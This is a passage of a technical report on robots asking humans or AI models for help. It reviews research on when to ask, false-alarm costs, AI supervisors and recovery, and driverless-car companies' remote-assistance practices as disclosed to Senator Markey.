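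Asking a person can also be unnecessary when the robot's sensors can supply the answer. When the simulated arm dropped an object, the best image classifier identified the cause only about 55 percent of the time, while a classifier that used force measurements from the wrist and gripper was right 98.6 percent of the time. Pathak and Krishna assign a sensor reading a cost of 0.5. At 98.6 percent accuracy, reading the sensors and then acting would cost about 1.6, far less than asking. The gap in accuracy is partly due to the simulator, which does not draw grip force, weight or friction. Real cameras may pick up clues such as a sagging arm.

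Pathak and Krishna also tested whether six vision-language models, which take images and text as input, would make this choice sensibly. None of the models changed how often it asked when the penalty for asking changed. Three asked in all or nearly all cases, whatever the penalty. The models' stated confidence didn't help either. One model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and another reported 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

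Asking a single question raised the share of correct diagnoses to between 70 and 81 percent in the four models with usable data. Without it, they did no better than always guessing the most common cause. The answers came from a script that used the same words as the model's list of options. When the script instead described the cause as a bystander might ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"), accuracy fell in two of the four models, from 79 to 54 percent and from 77 to 48 percent.

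Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of leaving it to the model. They tested six small models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and leading models may be better at deciding when to ask.

### Asking only when help is likely to work

In the worked example, the person is equally likely to help every time. In practice, some problems are easier to solve from a distance than others. An uncertainty threshold doesn't account for this because it depends only on how uncertain the robot is.

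Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy, which is a program that chooses actions from what the robot observes, to choose between carrying on and requesting help. It runs on a robot that explores unfamiliar ground and sometimes gets stuck or keeps covering the same area. A remote operator can help by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to.

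The training was offline, so the policy learned from recorded missions and did not experiment on live operators. The records came from 134 simulated missions, with extra interventions generated by a model of how 27 people had placed waypoints in an earlier study. The policy learned to maximize a running total of rewards:

- Each step earns 1 point if the robot explores new ground and loses 1 if it does not.
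- A request that leads to a waypoint and then to new ground earns between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much ground the robot gains.
- A request that leads to a waypoint but no new ground loses 1 point.
- If nobody responds, the request loses 1 point if the robot makes progress anyway and earns 1 if it stays stuck.

During training, the same network learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much an intervention would help. Learning these predictions improved the policy, although they do not trigger requests directly. In the user study, requests clustered in situations where the robot was predicted to make little progress on its own and, among those, where the predicted benefit of help was high.

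This reward credits the operator with any progress after an intervention, even progress the robot would have made anyway. Jiang and colleagues therefore replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more with help, so the interventions did have an effect, at least in simulation.

They also tried a simpler version that requests help whenever predicted progress is below one cutoff and predicted benefit is above another. In simulation, its gain in explored area over fixed thresholds was more than half that of the full policy. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit from the two predictions alone, without reinforcement learning.

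The physical test used a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, outdoors. Twenty participants each supervised it for three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed thresholds and one with alerts from the learned policy. The fixed thresholds triggered an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. Throughout each session, participants also had to check the labels the robot gave to objects it detected.

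| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | n/a | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored about 14 percent more ground with the learned policy than with fixed thresholds, and participants received 37 percent fewer alerts and reported less workload. All three differences were statistically significant, but the differences in trust were not, and the improvement in recovery time fell just short of significance (p = .056).

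Workload was highest when the robot never asked for anything. Participants had to keep glancing at it to see whether it was stuck, and several said that alerts let them check objects without doing this. If a robot makes no requests, the reviewer has to supervise it continuously.

The participants were mostly novices, and the study covered one task at one site. Unlike a held robot, the robot in the study could work itself free while participants ignored an alert, so a needless alert took up attention but little robot time. A false hold takes up both. The reward also counted explored ground and had no term for damage, so the policy learned to send alerts when the robot was stuck, not when it was in danger. Even with the learned policy, more than a third of alerts did not lead to an intervention followed by progress.

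### Why an accurate alarm can be a poor trigger

A request is useless if it comes too late for any answer to work. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured when that point arrives by replaying the same moments of a simulated arm's work in different ways:

1. Run the task normally and save the complete state of the simulator and the robot's policy every few steps.
2. Restore a saved state and let the robot continue, several times over, with small random disturbances to its movements. Count how often it succeeds.
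3. Restore the same state and run a scripted recovery first. The arm freezes, releases anything it is holding, pulls back and then resumes the task.
4. Find the last saved state from which the robot still has at least an even chance of success. This is the "recoverability horizon".

Researchers analyzed 66 failures of one policy in detail. If the robot could only continue, 14 of the failed runs contained a saved state with an even chance of success. With a scripted recovery as a second option, 34 did. Whether a run can still be rescued therefore depends on what help is available. A skilled person might have rescued more, but the researchers did not test this.

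In those 34 runs, the horizon typically came at about step 64 of 220. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm had stopped moving caught 88 percent of all failures, but at step 133 on average. The alarm was late partly because the horizon came so early, since an alarm at a random time would also come too late in about 73 percent of recoverable failures.

False alarms were an even bigger problem. The researchers calculated what happens if every alarm makes the robot stop and start over, assuming that a reset takes as long as ten typical successful attempts. Catching a failure at step 133 instead of letting it run to step 220 saves about 0.09 resets' worth of time. A false alarm wastes about 1.24 resets' worth, because the robot has to reset and repeat a task it would have finished. One false alarm therefore cancels the time saved by about 14 correct alarms.

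At the measured rates, 137 of 1,000 attempts would fail and the monitor would catch about 121 of those, saving the equivalent of 11 resets. It would also interrupt about 63 of the 863 successful attempts, losing the equivalent of 78 resets. The monitor would break even if it interrupted about 1 percent of successful attempts, but it interrupted 7 percent. Even a monitor that caught every failure immediately would break even at only about 3 percent.

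Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues repeated the comparison with five monitors. The monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of accuracy and timing, but none of 15 cost comparisons showed a lower cost for acting on the alarms than for never intervening. This is partly because every failure in the data was a timeout at step 220. A score that just counts elapsed steps can separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly, but only near the end, when there is little left to save.

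These results do not carry over directly to human review. A reviewer who sees a false alarm can tell the robot to go on, so the robot loses a few seconds instead of a whole attempt. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable with human review than with an automatic reset, up to the limit of the reviewer's attention. The calculation also counts only the time lost to a failure. If a failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

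The point about timing does apply when a robot asks a person, and more strictly, because the person takes time to answer. *PREFAIL* (2026), a study of failure prediction in lifting tasks, counts a correct prediction as a false positive if it comes too late for an intervention to work. If a person has to answer first, the alarm must come earlier still, by the length of the response time, unless holding the action stops the situation from getting worse.

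### Interventions that spoil good runs

Even a well-timed intervention can ruin a run that would have succeeded. It improves the overall success rate only if

failure rate × share of failures rescued > success rate × share of successes spoiled.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on software agents. Their critic, a model that predicts failure, rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94 percent of the time. Yet letting the critic interrupt lowered one agent's success rate on a set of questions by about 26 percentage points. That agent often went wrong after an interruption even when it had been on course to succeed.

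On simulated household tasks, a different agent failed 89 percent of the time without help. Interventions rescued 12 percent of its failures and spoiled 56 percent of its successes. They still helped overall because the agent had so few successes to spoil. They rescued about 10.7 percent of all tasks (0.89 × 0.12) and spoiled about 6.2 percent (0.11 × 0.56). When a robot succeeds more often on its own, interventions must spoil a smaller share of its successes to be worthwhile. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 tasks before switching on interventions. A pilot of that size should reveal whether interventions do serious harm, but it gives only a rough estimate of the rate for whichever outcome is rare.

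The rule applies to human reviewers too. A reviewer who changes a correct action turns a success into a failure, and a record of only the failures that reviewers prevented would not show this.

### Retrying and retreating

The simplest alternatives to asking a person don't need a second model. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a learned corrector with simpler responses on a simulated two-armed robot in four tasks. When the robot appeared to stall, the corrector, a small neural network trained on earlier rescues, took over for 40 steps and then handed back control. In other runs, a script moved the arms back to where they had been 120 steps earlier, or the robot paused.

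The robot's policy is partly random, so the robot can succeed once and fail the next time from the same starting scene. Sheng and colleagues therefore also reran every scene with no intervention, as a placebo.

The learned corrector raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points on one task, hitting a block with a hammer, and made no detectable difference on the other three. The scripted retreat, triggered only by a timer, raised success on the hammer task by 15.3 points. The researchers detected no difference between the two methods but could not establish that the methods were equivalent.

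The corrector appeared to rescue 63.5 percent of failed attempts at the hammer task, but 43.2 percent of the failed attempts also succeeded with the placebo, a plain rerun. About two-thirds of the apparent rescues would therefore have happened anyway. Tests of human help need the same control, or the reviewer will get credit for successes the robot would have had on a rerun without help.

A hold gives a reviewer time to act, but in this test pausing alone changed the robot's success rate by less than two percentage points.

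Sheng and colleagues estimate that a system able to recognize a failed attempt, put the objects back and try again would gain about 20 points on the hammer task, in the same range as their best interventions. Putting the objects back takes no effort in a simulator, but in a home or a warehouse it may require a person, in which case retrying would still interrupt someone.

A retreat can also do harm. On a task of placing one object to the left of another, the retreat spoiled successes 12.6 points more often than a plain rerun did, although the estimate is imprecise. Sheng and colleagues warn that a badly timed retreat on a physical robot could cause a collision. They suggest running a few hundred paired trials on each task before letting a robot correct itself.

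### AI models as first reviewers

Unlike a script, a stronger AI model can analyze the scene and suggest a new response. It can also answer at any hour without needing anyone's attention. To replace a reviewer, though, it has to detect the problem in time, choose a good response and get the robot to carry it out.

Noticing danger at the right time is hard. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on recordings of mobile robots moving around people and obstacles. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events, such as coming too close to someone. The best configurations gave some warning of 84 of them, but no configuration gave more than 19 warnings at a useful time, even with the most generous time window, five seconds. The configuration with 19 useful warnings gave 49 too early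 and 11 too late, and gave no warning of 7 events. If each early warning held the robot, the robot would stop long before a reviewer had anything to judge.

Handing over decisions has worked better, at least in simulation. Zhang, Xiang and Fleming (2026), in *Know When to Escalate*, paired a small local model with a stronger one in the cloud, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A critic estimates whether the local model can still handle the task. If the critic's score falls below one threshold, the cloud model takes over until the score rises above a second, higher threshold. The gap between the thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth between the models.

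On 120 simulated object-rearrangement tasks, the local model alone succeeded 64.2 percent of the time and the cloud model alone 91.7 percent. The combination sent about a quarter of requests to the cloud and succeeded 92.5 percent of the time. Its typical delay between actions was 0.8 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for the cloud model alone.

In 20 difficult situations, the robot always finished the task when the model taking over received a record of what the robot had already done and which actions had failed. Without this record, the robot succeeded only 25 percent of the time. A person who takes over halfway through a task presumably needs a similar record. Zhang and colleagues did not test the system with sensor noise, unreliable networks or failing hardware.

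RoboHarness-Zero comes closer to an AI supervisor. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in charge of a Xiaomi robot policy in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. The policy normally controls the robot. About every eight seconds of movement, Astra checks the camera images for progress on the current step. If the robot has stalled or chosen the wrong object, Astra rewords the instruction. If the robot then fails physically, typically twice on the same step, Astra can write code that moves the arm directly for a limited time before handing back control.

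In one scene, the robot had to pick up a tool for peeling a cucumber and put it on a cutting board, but it reached for the drawer without picking up the peeler. Astra told it to fetch the green-handled peeler, but the robot delivered a knife. Astra itself then moved the gripper to the peeler and returned control to the policy, which finished the task.

Supervision by Astra raised the robot's success rate from 57.5 to 70.5 percent. With Astra, the robot succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes it had failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 it had solved alone. Repeating the original instruction at regular intervals without Astra gave a success rate of 56.5 percent, so the gain did not come from repetition. Astra intervened in all 11 of the new failures, but the robot also failed in those scenes when it only received repeated instructions, so chance may explain some of them.

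Recovery after an intervention was the weak point. Shen and colleagues examined 35 failed attempts at individual skills in runs supervised by another model, GPT-6.1 Sol. After the model intervened, the robot recovered in 11 cases and left the step unfinished in 22; two were unclear. Astra did better, with the robot completing the step after 20 of 35 first interventions that directly followed an error. The robot did not complete it after 13, and two cases were unclear. Common problems included corrective grasps that missed and handovers after which the policy could not find its target. In three scenes, Astra's tool kept the gripper closed after a missed grasp, which prevented a second try.

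Supervision was also slow. Each run needed an average of 71 requests to Astra, and waiting for replies took 87 percent of the total time. The benefit also shrinks as the robot improves. Shen and colleagues calculate that for a policy that already succeeds 95 percent of the time, a supervisor with Astra's rescue rate would have to preserve about 98 percent of the successes to match the success rate without supervision. Astra preserved 90 percent in this test.

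Neither RoboHarness-Zero nor the cloud model was compared with a human reviewer on the same scenes, so it is unclear how many more scenes a person would have rescued. The failures suggest that a remote reviewer who could only name the right object would often run into the same limit as Astra, because the robot would still have to grasp the object. After repeated missed grasps, the robot may need someone who can drive the arm remotely or walk over and move the object by hand.

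## What happens between the hold and the answer?

After a robot stops and asks for help, its request has to reach a suitable person, and the answer has to come back while it is still useful. Developers seldom publish how they arrange this. The fullest public account comes from driverless-vehicle companies, which answered a US senator's questions in 2026.

### The Markey inquiry

In February, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The questions covered what remote staff may do, how often they step in, how long messages take, how the companies train and screen staff, and what happens if the connection fails. Aurora (2026) and the other six replied by letter. The office then sent follow-up questions and published its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*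 (2026).

The findings rest on letters in which the companies describe their systems, not on operating records. All seven declined to disclose how often their staff intervene, and several treated their internal procedures as trade secrets. The letters are therefore good evidence of how the systems were designed, but weak evidence of how well they work.

### One request, step by step

A request passes through about ten steps, and each one guards against a different failure.

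| Step | Design choice | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Which movements to halt, and how abruptly | The robot carries out the doubtful action before anyone answers |
| Reach a safe state | Where and in what position to wait | The stopped robot becomes a hazard |
| Save the task state | What to record about finished steps, failed attempts and held objects | The robot repeats or skips a step afterward |
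| Package the evidence | Which images, readings and plans to send | The reviewer decides without seeing the problem |
| Queue by urgency | How to rank waiting requests | An urgent request waits behind a trivial one |
| Assign a reviewer | Who is qualified, and who is responsible | An unqualified person answers, or nobody does |
| Receive the answer | How to tie it to one robot and one action | The robot applies an answer to the wrong question |
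| Check the present scene | Which facts must still be true | The robot acts on an outdated approval |
| Resume or abandon | When to stop trying | The robot stays stuck or keeps asking the same thing |
| Log | What to keep, and for how long | Nobody can reconstruct a bad decision |

In a typical case described by Motional, one of its cars encounters unusual traffic controls at a pickup area, stops safely, and sends the remote center a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent in Las Vegas approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it determines that the maneuver is safe.

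Some robots request help without stopping completely. Waymo says its cars keep making driving decisions while they wait, and resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. A designer has to decide whether to halt the whole robot or only the action in doubt. A picking arm, for example, can delay its next movement but keep its vacuum gripper on.

Recording what the robot has already tried matters as much as stopping it. When Zhang and colleagues handed difficult tasks from one AI model to another without a list of failed actions, the robot finished only a quarter of them. A human reviewer also needs to know the robot's planned actions. Zoox gives its remote staff a tool that shows these along with what the car sees and hears. Motional's agents can use the car's exterior cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. This protects passengers' privacy, but agents cannot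 see when a passenger is about to open a door.

Requests differ widely in urgency. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. If staff answered them in order of arrival, one car could block a lane while someone checked another car for litter. Urgency can also depend on where the other robots are. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted that some robotaxis blocked others during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025. Clearing the jam could require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats every request as independent. None of the seven companies explained in its letter how it ranks waiting requests.

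Software usually chooses the reviewer. Waymo matches each request with an available agent certified for that type of request, and reassigns it if the agent logs out. Tesla's remote staff can connect to a car only when the software assigns them one. If remote help fails, Motional's car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone in person.

The last step, logging, lets a company learn from the earlier ones. May Mobility adds every proposal from its agents to the vehicle's log and records the agents' screens. The company does not keep the raw data streamed to an agent after the session ends, so without the recordings an investigator would know what the agent proposed but not what the agent was looking at.

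Logs can also show which problems the robot has learned to handle. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. Motional did not give totals, so these shares do not show whether requests became rarer.

### The forms an answer can take

The reviewer's answer can be anything from a single click to several minutes of driving the robot. The further down the table an answer is, the more information the reviewer generally needs and the more of the robot's job they take over.

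| Answer | What the reviewer needs to know | What the reviewer decides | What the robot still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether one proposed action is acceptable | Whether it goes ahead | What to propose, and how to carry it out |
| Choice from a list | How the options differ | Which option to use | Which options to offer, and how to carry them out |
| New waypoint | The layout of the space around the robot | Where to go next | The exact route and speed |
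| Corrected plan | The scene along the whole plan, and the robot's limits | The path or the order of steps | How to move along the path or carry out each step |
| Direct control | A continuous and current view | Every movement | Little beyond safety limits, such as a maximum speed |

A yes can transfer more authority than the table suggests. May Mobility's agents approve driving choices that could take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behavior, so one click can lift a restriction the designers set deliberately. A no leaves the robot without an alternative, so a robot that accepts only yes or no may have to propose one plan after another until the reviewer approves one.

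A list of options works only if it contains a good one. KnowNo adds the choice "an option not listed here", which lets the reviewer report that none of the others is suitable. Reviewers who give waypoints or corrected plans can suggest something the robot did not propose, but they must understand the space well enough not to send the robot somewhere it can't go.

### The ROADS comparison

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested three forms of answer on a simulated highway. Cars approached road works that they could not or were not allowed to handle alone, and a remote operator had to guide them through with a mouse and keyboard. The operator did this in one of three ways:

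- **Path planning:** choose one of up to three paths that the software suggests.
- **Waypoint guidance:** click a series of points, which the software connects.
- **Trajectory guidance:** draw the path by dragging the mouse.

In every case, the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions, but it did not check whether the operator's path led out of the road works.

The 23 participants each tried all three methods with one, two, three and four cars needing help at once. That made 12 rounds and 30 requests for help per person. Each request covered 600 meters of road, and participants had two minutes to resolve all the requests in a round.

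| | Path planning | Waypoints | Drawn path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest inputs per request, without zooming out | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 20-point scale) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Deviation from the lane center (summed over the route) | 96 | 132 | 130 |

Path planning was significantly better than both alternatives on the last three measures. Participants also ranked it first and left stopped cars waiting the least time when using it. They missed the most requests when they had to draw paths, and the gap widened sharply when four cars needed help at once. Across all three methods, average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

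The paper's statements about satisfaction do not fit its data. The abstract reports lower satisfaction with path planning, and the discussion concludes that participants were most satisfied with two simultaneous requests. But Colley and colleagues describe a scale on which lower scores are better. By that reading, participants were most satisfied with path planning, and more satisfied with one request than with two.

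The experiment favored path planning because the suggestions always included at least one good path. A real car that can produce a good path may need only permission to use it. If it stopped because it couldn't find a path, a list of its own suggestions is unlikely to help. The software also generated the suggestions to fit the lanes, so the small deviation from the lane center is partly due to the software rather than the operator.

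Colley and colleagues recommend path planning as the default, with waypoints available when no suggested path is good enough. That seems right, and it should apply to other robots that can list their options. A picking arm could highlight three parcels and let the crew chief click elsewhere if all three were wrong. But the participants were novices aged 18 to 28, and the simulation had no network delay, so the scores come from close to ideal conditions.

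Eye tracking in the same study suggests that reviewers should not have to manage the queue themselves. When several cars needed help, participants spent only a few percent of their time looking at the list of waiting requests. One participant proposed having the main view switch automatically to the most urgent car after a short warning.

### How companies divide authority

Six of the seven companies in the Markey inquiry told the senator that their remote staff do not drive. Tesla was the exception.

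| Company | What remote staff may do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice, which the truck follows only if it finds a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, or direct the car to move or stop |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input, which the car can override |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, move it a short distance at low speed, or drive it at up to 10 mph |
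| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a separate team could move a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |

Tesla describes direct control as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and has granted access. Software then limits the speed to 10 mph and checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla says it allows this so that a remote operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a company employee to reach it.

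Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the company's Event Response Team as certified for more complex tasks. The team works with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained team member could prompt it to creep forward at a fixed steering angle until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

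Tesla's direct control is remote driving under Shi and colleagues' test if the operator's commands go straight to the car's controllers. Waymo's tool is harder to classify. Waymo says it does not use remote drivers, but it does not explain in its letter whether the prompt goes to the car's planning software or straight to the steering and motors.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026) rejects the companies' distinction. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The label "remote driver" is too broad for a worker who checks whether a seat is clean. But he is right that an answer called "advice" can still cause harm, because the car may act on it.

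### When no answer arrives

A robot that asks for permission needs a rule for what to do if nobody replies. In the search-and-rescue experiment described earlier, the robot with a planner carried on after ten seconds without a reply. That rule may be acceptable for a routine step, but it is a bad one for an action that a safety check has held.

Reviewers may not answer because the network is down, they are all busy, the alert never reached them, or they are still studying the picture. None of these reasons makes the action safer. If silence counts as approval, the gate only delays dangerous actions that get no answer. In the earlier warehouse example, if no crew chief were available and the arm went ahead after a minute, all 18 bad picks that the stricter threshold caught would still go wrong.

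A robot is also most likely to get no answer when it most needs one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out both traffic signals and cellular networks. The outage therefore gave cars more reasons to ask for help and made it harder for them to reach anyone who could provide it.

A robot may still go ahead without an answer if the uncertainty that prompted its request is resolved. For example, if a delivery truck blocking the road drives off, a self-driving car no longer needs a way around it and can cancel its request. The log should record whether the robot continued because of new evidence, as here, or because time had passed, since an observer would see it ask, wait and move on in both cases.

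The companies' vehicles usually default to stopping somewhere safer. If no specialist responds, Aurora's truck should carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, and Motional's move to a safe position or stay in one. A robot that regularly exchanges short signals with the control center can react faster, because it can tell a dead connection, where waiting is pointless, from a slow reviewer.

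### When waiting is the greater danger

Sometimes the robot cannot safely stay where it is. In the San Francisco outage, Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but occasionally requested confirmation first as a safety check. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that these requests spiked and formed a backlog, and that the resulting delays in some cases added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

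A blocked road can also hold up people who have nothing to do with the robot. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, an announcement by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports several cases in which driverless vehicles drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. It does not link these cases to slow answers from remote staff, but a car that waits for an answer in front of a fire station causes the same obstruction, even if stopping was the right decision.

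Despite these dangers, the robot should not treat silence as approval. It needs a fallback action that its designers approved in advance and that avoids them without carrying out the held action. The fallback has to be ready before the hold begins, because there may be nobody available to choose one when time runs out.

A car's usual fallback is to pull over. A robot arm holding a heavy load over a walkway needs a different one, because the load may slip or the vacuum may fail if the arm keeps waiting. The arm should lower the load onto a clear surface nearby, which it can do only if it found that surface before lifting anything and has kept checking that the surface is still clear.

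The hardest case is a robot that is supporting a person. A robot lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair might stop halfway because it cannot tell whether the wheelchair's brakes are on. The chair may roll away if the robot continues, but waiting leaves the patient hanging in the air, possibly in pain. Lowering the patient back onto the bed is probably the best fallback, but that could fail if the patient has started to slip or panic. A robot should therefore not begin such a lift unless someone in the room can step in, and it should ask about the brakes while the patient is still lying down.

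Designers could avoid many other dangerous holds the same way, by placing the check before stopping becomes risky, such as before the arm lifts the load or the car enters the intersection. This is not always possible, because some problems appear only once the action is underway.

### When the answer arrives too late

The reviewer's answer can also arrive after the scene has changed. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 11 meters in eight seconds, enough to move from the sidewalk into the path the reviewer has just approved.

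To protect against this, a system can label each answer with the request's ID, the exact action it covers and an expiry time. The robot can then discard an answer that has expired, that it has already used, or that refers to a plan it has since changed. May Mobility's system, for example, blocks expired commands. Before it moves, the robot can also compare the current scene with the one the reviewer saw.

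That comparison needs a tolerance. If every small change cancels the approval, a car on a busy street will never be able to act on one, because someone is always moving. But the car may go ahead after a child has stepped off the curb if only large changes cancel it. Checking the facts the approval depended on, such as whether the path is still clear, makes more sense than measuring how much the picture has changed.

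The companies in the Markey inquiry say their vehicles make this kind of check. Waymo cites a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because it has detected a bicyclist who will soon be in the way. Zoox says that if a remote worker's information is out of date, the car will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

Markey's office doubts these assurances, citing a National Transportation Safety Board investigation. The investigation found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The office asks whether a slow connection had given the worker an outdated view, but it offers no evidence that this was the cause.

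Whatever the cause, the incident shows that a final check by the robot may not catch a wrong or outdated answer. A car can detect a bicyclist itself, so it can delay an approved maneuver until the bicyclist has gone. But it asks a person whether a bus is loading children because its own software can't tell with enough confidence. If the answer is bad, the same software has to detect the error, and it may be no better at recognizing the stop sign than it was when the car asked.

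The robot can therefore recheck only the facts that it perceives reliably. It depends on the reviewer for the rest, so the reviewer has to keep watching until the maneuver is over and needs a way to withdraw the approval. The ROADS interface lacked a quick way to delete a path and stop a car that had already set off, which Colley and colleagues call a notable omission. In a real system, the reviewer would need this control most when a correct approval became wrong a few seconds after it was given.

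## How long does an answer take, and how long can the robot wait?

A held robot needs an answer before its situation gets worse. The response time has five parts, and different things slow each one.

| Part of the response time | What lengthens it |
|---|---|
| Sending the request | A slow or overloaded network |
| Waiting for a reviewer | More requests than the staff on duty can handle |
| Building situation awareness | An unfamiliar scene, or a request that does not state the problem |
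| Deciding | Several plausible answers, or a complicated form of reply |
| Sending the answer back | A slow or overloaded network |

The robot also needs time to act on the answer, because a car takes a few seconds to brake and an arm has to lower its load. A review can prevent harm only if

response time + time to act < time until harm.

The answer must reach a moving robot while it can still stop or steer clear, which may be well before impact. If the robot is stopped, the answer must arrive early enough for it to reach a safer state before its current one becomes unsafe.

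A single request can have both kinds of deadline. In the ROADS simulation by Colley and colleagues, each car approached the road works at about 120 km/h and asked for help with 200 meters of planned path left. The car would cover that distance in six seconds, so it would have to slow down or stop if the answer took longer. Once it stopped, it would block its lane and a jam would build up behind it, because the simulated traffic was not allowed to overtake there.

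To judge whether a robot will meet its deadline, designers need to know how long the slowest answers take, not just the average. If nine answers take 5 seconds and the tenth takes 95, the average is 14 seconds, but a robot that can wait only 30 seconds will miss its deadline one time in ten. Of the seven companies in the Markey inquiry, only Waymo described its total response time, and in its letter it gave only an average, "a matter of seconds".

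### How much of the delay is the network

The senator had asked how long it takes for a person to start on a request and how long the vehicle then takes to carry out the instruction. Most of the answers covered only latency, which is the time data spends traveling between vehicle and reviewer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way figures:

| Company | Typical latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
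|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, reviewers in the US | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, reviewers overseas | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional, vehicle to reviewer | 300 | Not reported |
| Motional, reviewer to vehicle | 80 | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Markey's office cites 2019 research by Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A remote driver steers by video, and at 45 mph a car travels about 6 meters in 300 milliseconds. The steering command then takes more time to reach the car. By the time the driver sees the effect of one correction, the car may already need another, so the driver can easily steer too far. At 10 mph, the top speed at which Tesla allows remote driving, the car travels about 1.3 meters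 in 300 milliseconds.

There is no agreed limit for remote driving. Mutzenich and colleagues cite the telecommunications company T-Systems, which holds that an image more than 50 milliseconds old is too old for useful interaction. Every latency in the table is above that. Tesla, whose staff may drive cars remotely, did not report its latency.

In remote assistance, by contrast, the network delays the request once and the answer once. For Waymo's overseas reviewers, these delays total half a second. If a reviewer took ten seconds to understand the scene and answer, the network would account for about 5 percent of the response time. Moving those reviewers to the United States would save only about 0.2 seconds per request. Markey's office treats the longer overseas latency as a safety risk but acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for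 remote assistance.

Latency matters most at the end of a review. A reviewer watching live video can react to changes until they send the answer, but not to anything that happens while the last video frame is traveling to them or the answer is traveling back. With May Mobility's worst-case latency in both directions, this gap would last one second, in which a pedestrian walks about 1.4 meters. With a still image, the gap would also include all the time the reviewer spent reading and deciding. Replacing still images with live video may therefore do more to prevent outdated answers than a faster network would.

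### How long people take to understand a remote scene

In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, 34 participants watched traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then placed the cars where they had last seen them. Mutzenich and colleagues report that participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout of a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast other cars were moving relative to their own. No video lasted longer than 20 seconds, so the experiment could not show how much more time they needed to judge speed.

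Mutzenich and colleagues also cite studies in which drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of developing hazards and about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over driving in a simulator.

A reviewer can sometimes answer faster than this. Lu's participants had to remember the whole scene, while a reviewer can keep looking at the screen and may need only one fact, such as whether a lane is clear. Plus One's crew chiefs only have to find a parcel in an image, which helps explain how an intervention can take about six seconds. But Lu's participants had the advantage of already watching when the video began, while a reviewer may have been dealing with a different robot a moment earlier.

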